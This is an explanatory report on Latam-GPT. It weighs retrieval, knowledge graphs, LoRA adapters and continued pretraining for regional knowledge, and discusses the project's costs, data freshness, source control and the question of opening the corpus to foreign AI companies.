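In September 2026, Poulenard and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with CENIA, compared the two methods on part of LatamQA, using 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles with one multiple-choice question each. They chose Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, because they wanted one that couldn't already answer most of the questions, so that any benefit from retrieval would show.

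For text retrieval, the program gave the model the five passages most similar to the question, each up to 512 tokens long. For the graph, another model, Mistral Small 3.2, extracted facts from the same articles. The simplest graph method listed the facts most similar to the question. A more complex one, G-Retriever, selected a connected group of facts and used a small trained network to summarize them in a form the model could use.

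The team built a second graph by giving the extraction model hints from the test questions. This gives an idea of how much better a graph could get, although nobody could do it in practice because real questions aren't known in advance.

| What the model received | Correct answers | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60.2% | |
| List of facts from the standard graph | 75.6% | 39% |
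| G-Retriever with the standard graph | 89.7% | 74% |
| G-Retriever with the graph built using hints | 91.4% | 78% |
| Text passages | 93.4% | 83% |

The abstract gives a 72% reduction for the standard graph. The scores work out at

(39.8 − 10.3) / 39.8 ≈ 74%,

which matches the paper's conclusion, so 72% is probably a leftover from an earlier draft.

Text scored higher overall, but the graph scored higher on food, with 93.0% against 87.4%. Articles about food share a lot of vocabulary, which may make it hard to find the right passage. The graph also used fewer tokens, an average of 875 per question compared with 2,814 for text.

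The comparison may favor G-Retriever because its network was trained on other LatamQA questions, while text retrieval involved no such training. With the same selection of facts but no network, the score was only 73.1%. Some of the difference could therefore come from training on questions in the test's format. Training a similar network without any facts would show how much, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

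### How far the result carries over

A 3-billion-parameter model given the right passages scored higher than any unaided model in the main LatamQA comparison, where the best score on Latin America was Mistral-large's 85.4%. The test with passages used only a subset of the questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but for written facts, access to the text seems to matter more than model size.

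The experiment made that text unusually easy to find. LatamQA's questions come from Wikipedia, and Poulenard and colleagues searched the same articles, so the collection always contained the answer, while a real library often wouldn't. The search also used the four answer options, which may name the dish or person in question and which people don't supply when they ask a chatbot something. It covered only articles in the right category.

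LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 is also roughly 23,000 times larger than the collection of articles, which contained 51 million characters, or about 13 million tokens. It would therefore contain far more passages that look relevant but aren't. Even in the small collection, about half of text retrieval's errors disappeared when the program searched only the correct article.

In Portuguese, text retrieval raised the score on 397 literature questions from 53.4% to 93.2%, which is encouraging but narrow evidence. There seems to be no published test of retrieval from CENIA's partner texts, or of Latam-GPT answering questions with retrieved text.

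Retrieval also does little to change a model's habits. If a teacher asks for an example of a great leader, the program won't necessarily search for a Latin American one, and the model may still offer George Washington. A few retrieved passages won't reliably make it write *vos tenés* either. Further training could change these habits, but nobody has shown that Latam-GPT's did.

### Small adapters for local speech

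For dialect, lighter fine-tuning is probably a better choice. Brookings suggested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + B × A

W is one of the model's large tables of parameters, and B and A are two much thinner ones. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million parameters. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 262,000 parameters together, or 0.4% as many as W.

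Brookings imagined separate adapters for Argentine, Brazilian and Chilean slang, or for national services such as Brazil's PIX payments, each taking days to train instead of months. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so it has to be retrained if the base model changes. It also inherits the base model's biases and its way of splitting words into tokens. Brookings treated CENIA's approach as a middle path between adapting a model and building one, but Latam-GPT also inherits both from Llama.

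### Cost, freshness, sources and control

Continued pretraining is expensive upfront. Florez's figure of $360,000 covers one training run and excludes salaries. Rivero breaks the initial funding down into about $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, which matches the usually reported total of $550,000. Interesante's *Can Latin America Build Its Own ChatGPT?* reported AWS credits worth $2 million. If that is right, the credits may explain much of the gap between the $550,000 and CEPAL's total of nearly $3 million.

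Retrieval costs less to set up but more per question, because the model has to read the passages every time. Reading takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 2,814 extra tokens, that is

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 2,814 ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per question.

At that rate, the extra reading would use as much computing as Latam-GPT's continued pretraining only after about 320 million questions. With a smaller model, it would take many more questions.

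Extracting a graph from the Wikipedia articles cost €72.26. At the same price per character, extracting one from all of Corpus 1.0 would cost about €1.7 million, several times as much as the training. A graph makes more sense for a small collection, such as one ministry's regulations.

Retrieval is better than training for information that changes. A model trained before Congress delayed Chile's data protection law will keep giving the old start date until someone retrains it, while a retrieval system needs only the new document. Durán acknowledged to El Cronista that keeping the data current was a challenge, and said agreements with national archives were part of the solution.

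Connecting a language model to the regional data also lets users check its sources. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes open data, is designing software that connects language models to public datasets and links each answer to its source, according to slides on CEPAL's website (2026). The model may still misreport a document, but readers can open the link and check. CENIA's promised catalogue would list Latam-GPT's training data but wouldn't show which text led to a particular answer.

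Control over the texts may matter most to the institutions that hold them. El Cronista reports that the project's data includes unpublished documents on human rights violations in Uruguay. An archive could keep such documents on its own server and decide who may search them. It could also withdraw a document if a family objected, which isn't possible once a model has been trained on it.

An archive that sends passages to a commercial chatbot gives up some control over them, because the foreign company running the chatbot sees them. Running an open-weight model on the archive's own machines would be safer. Latam-GPT could be used for this, but a newer, smaller model would be cheaper and possibly better.

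### When foreign developers train on the corpus

If CENIA publishes the corpus as promised, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba will be able to download it too. Araujo would consider that a success, since the goal is for every model to learn about the region. Levy Daniel suggests that, instead of spending money on a model, CENIA's partners could press leading AI companies to include the corpus in their training data.

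Microsoft estimated that 24% of working-age Chileans and 20.2% of Brazilians used AI in the second quarter of 2026, TeleSemana reported. Most of them presumably use foreign products, so far more Hondurans would benefit if ChatGPT learned more about Honduras than if Latam-GPT did.

In RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Soto attributed much of AI's growth to open data and software and proposed open sharing as the region's approach.

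Others would see a loss, because libraries and universities would collect and clean the text and foreign companies would charge their users for the result. Interesante compared datasets to raw materials that Latin America exports and then buys back as finished products. A session at LACIGF, a regional forum on internet governance, called for local AI that does not reproduce dependence and data extraction.

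Publishing the data would also help local developers, though Levy Daniel doubts that many have the computers and engineers to use it. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes one case in Brazil where developers trained a small model on a selection from GigaVerbo, an open collection of Portuguese text, along with legal documents and Wikipedia. GigaVerbo's second version has about 320 billion tokens, slightly more than Corpus 1.0, according to *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026).

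That mixture has 20.1 billion tokens. By Florez's formula, training a billion-parameter model on it for one pass takes about a thousandth of the computing that Latam-GPT needed, or roughly $350 at the same prices. The real cost would be higher because developers run many experiments, but a university department could afford it. The Manacá team recorded the source of each piece of text, so others can check the mixture.

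Foreign companies' use of Corpus 1.0 might make less difference than either side expects, because it would be a tiny part of their training data and their filters could remove much of it. To benefit much from the text, a company would have to save it for late in training, as CENIA did. This is a reason to negotiate with companies rather than just put the files online.

The partners' bargaining position depends on what CENIA publishes, because companies have much less reason to pay for texts they can download for free. CENIA could release the texts that are free of copyright and offer the rest through a search service or a paid licence, if the partners agreed. Companies would then have a reason to pay for material they couldn't get elsewhere.
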